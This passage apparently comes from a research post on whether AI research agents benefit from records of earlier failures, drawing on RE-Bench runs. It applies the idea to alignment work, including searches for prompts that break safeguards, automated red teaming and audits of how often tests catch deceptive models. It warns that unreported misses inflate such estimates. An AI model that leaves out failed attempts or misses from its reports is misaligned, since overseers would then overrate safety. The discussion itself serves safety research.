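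Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90% of the total cost. They take this as a measure of what agents waste by rediscovering dead ends, which seems to imply that a complete record would save much more. But most tries fail in any search. In the model with 100 candidates, agents that share everything still fail on 98% of their tries. The runs also covered 21 models attempting the same seven tasks, so repeated failures were inevitable.

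In a more informative experiment on five of these tasks, they gave one agent a paper-style account of an existing solution with its code, and gave another a structured record that also included earlier agents' failures. Both had eight hours and up to $50 of model usage to beat the existing solution. The agent with the record of failures made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On a programming-contest task, it settled on a good approach after nine minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to notice the same idea. On another task, the agent without the record tried an approach that didn't work, gave up, forgot about it and tried it again more than five hours later.

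The agent with the record finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of the tasks it lost, it stuck to a design recommended in the record, while its competitor found a faster way to compress the inputs that wasn't in the record. With an older model, the agent with the record won both of the tasks it lost here. Five tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from a three-to-two split. The record also contained tips about what works, and the nine-minute start came from one of those, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of recorded failures. It does suggest that knowing about failures saves weaker agents more time, and that stronger agents may do better if they treat the record as advice.

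The search model also assumes that a failed test rules a candidate out. If the test missed the working method 20% of the time, agents that shared failures and never retried them would fail to find it in 20% of searches, no matter how fast they worked. Agents with no memory would take 125 tries on average but would eventually find it. Sharing is safest when the record also includes the strength of each test, so that agents can return to weakly tested candidates after trying everything else.

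### Which alignment tasks fit which model

Tasks with a quick and trustworthy test fit the search model. Examples are finding a training method that reduces a measured fault, searching for a prompt that breaks a model's safeguards, and tuning a probe against held-out data. These are close to what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks. For them, a laboratory may gain overall by giving up some record-keeping to double its speed, as long as its agents don't all try the same things and it can afford the compute.

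The first model fits decisions about what to work on, such as whether to keep funding sparse autoencoders, whether a family of monitoring methods is reliable enough to build on, or how to split compute between research directions. No single experiment reveals the right answer, so people have to infer it from how often each approach has worked. In the early stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the research directions, but in later stages, agents propose directions too. Gaps in the record would then affect both which directions agents propose and which ones people choose.

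Safety assessments are closer to this second group, although the missing results may be different. When auditors estimate how often a test catches a deceptive model, every unreported miss raises the estimate. Running ten times as many audits won't correct that, for the same reason that 1,000 filtered experiments didn't correct the 71%.

Many tasks belong to both groups. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, in which agents attack a model to find its weaknesses, involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. A search for an attack can stop at the first success, so its failures matter little to the agents that ran it. But if the developer later cites the search as evidence that attacks are rare, readers need to know how many attempts the agents made and how many succeeded. Developers usually can't predict which searches they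 will cite this way. Counting attempts and successes for each method takes very little effort, even when nobody has time to read the full logs.
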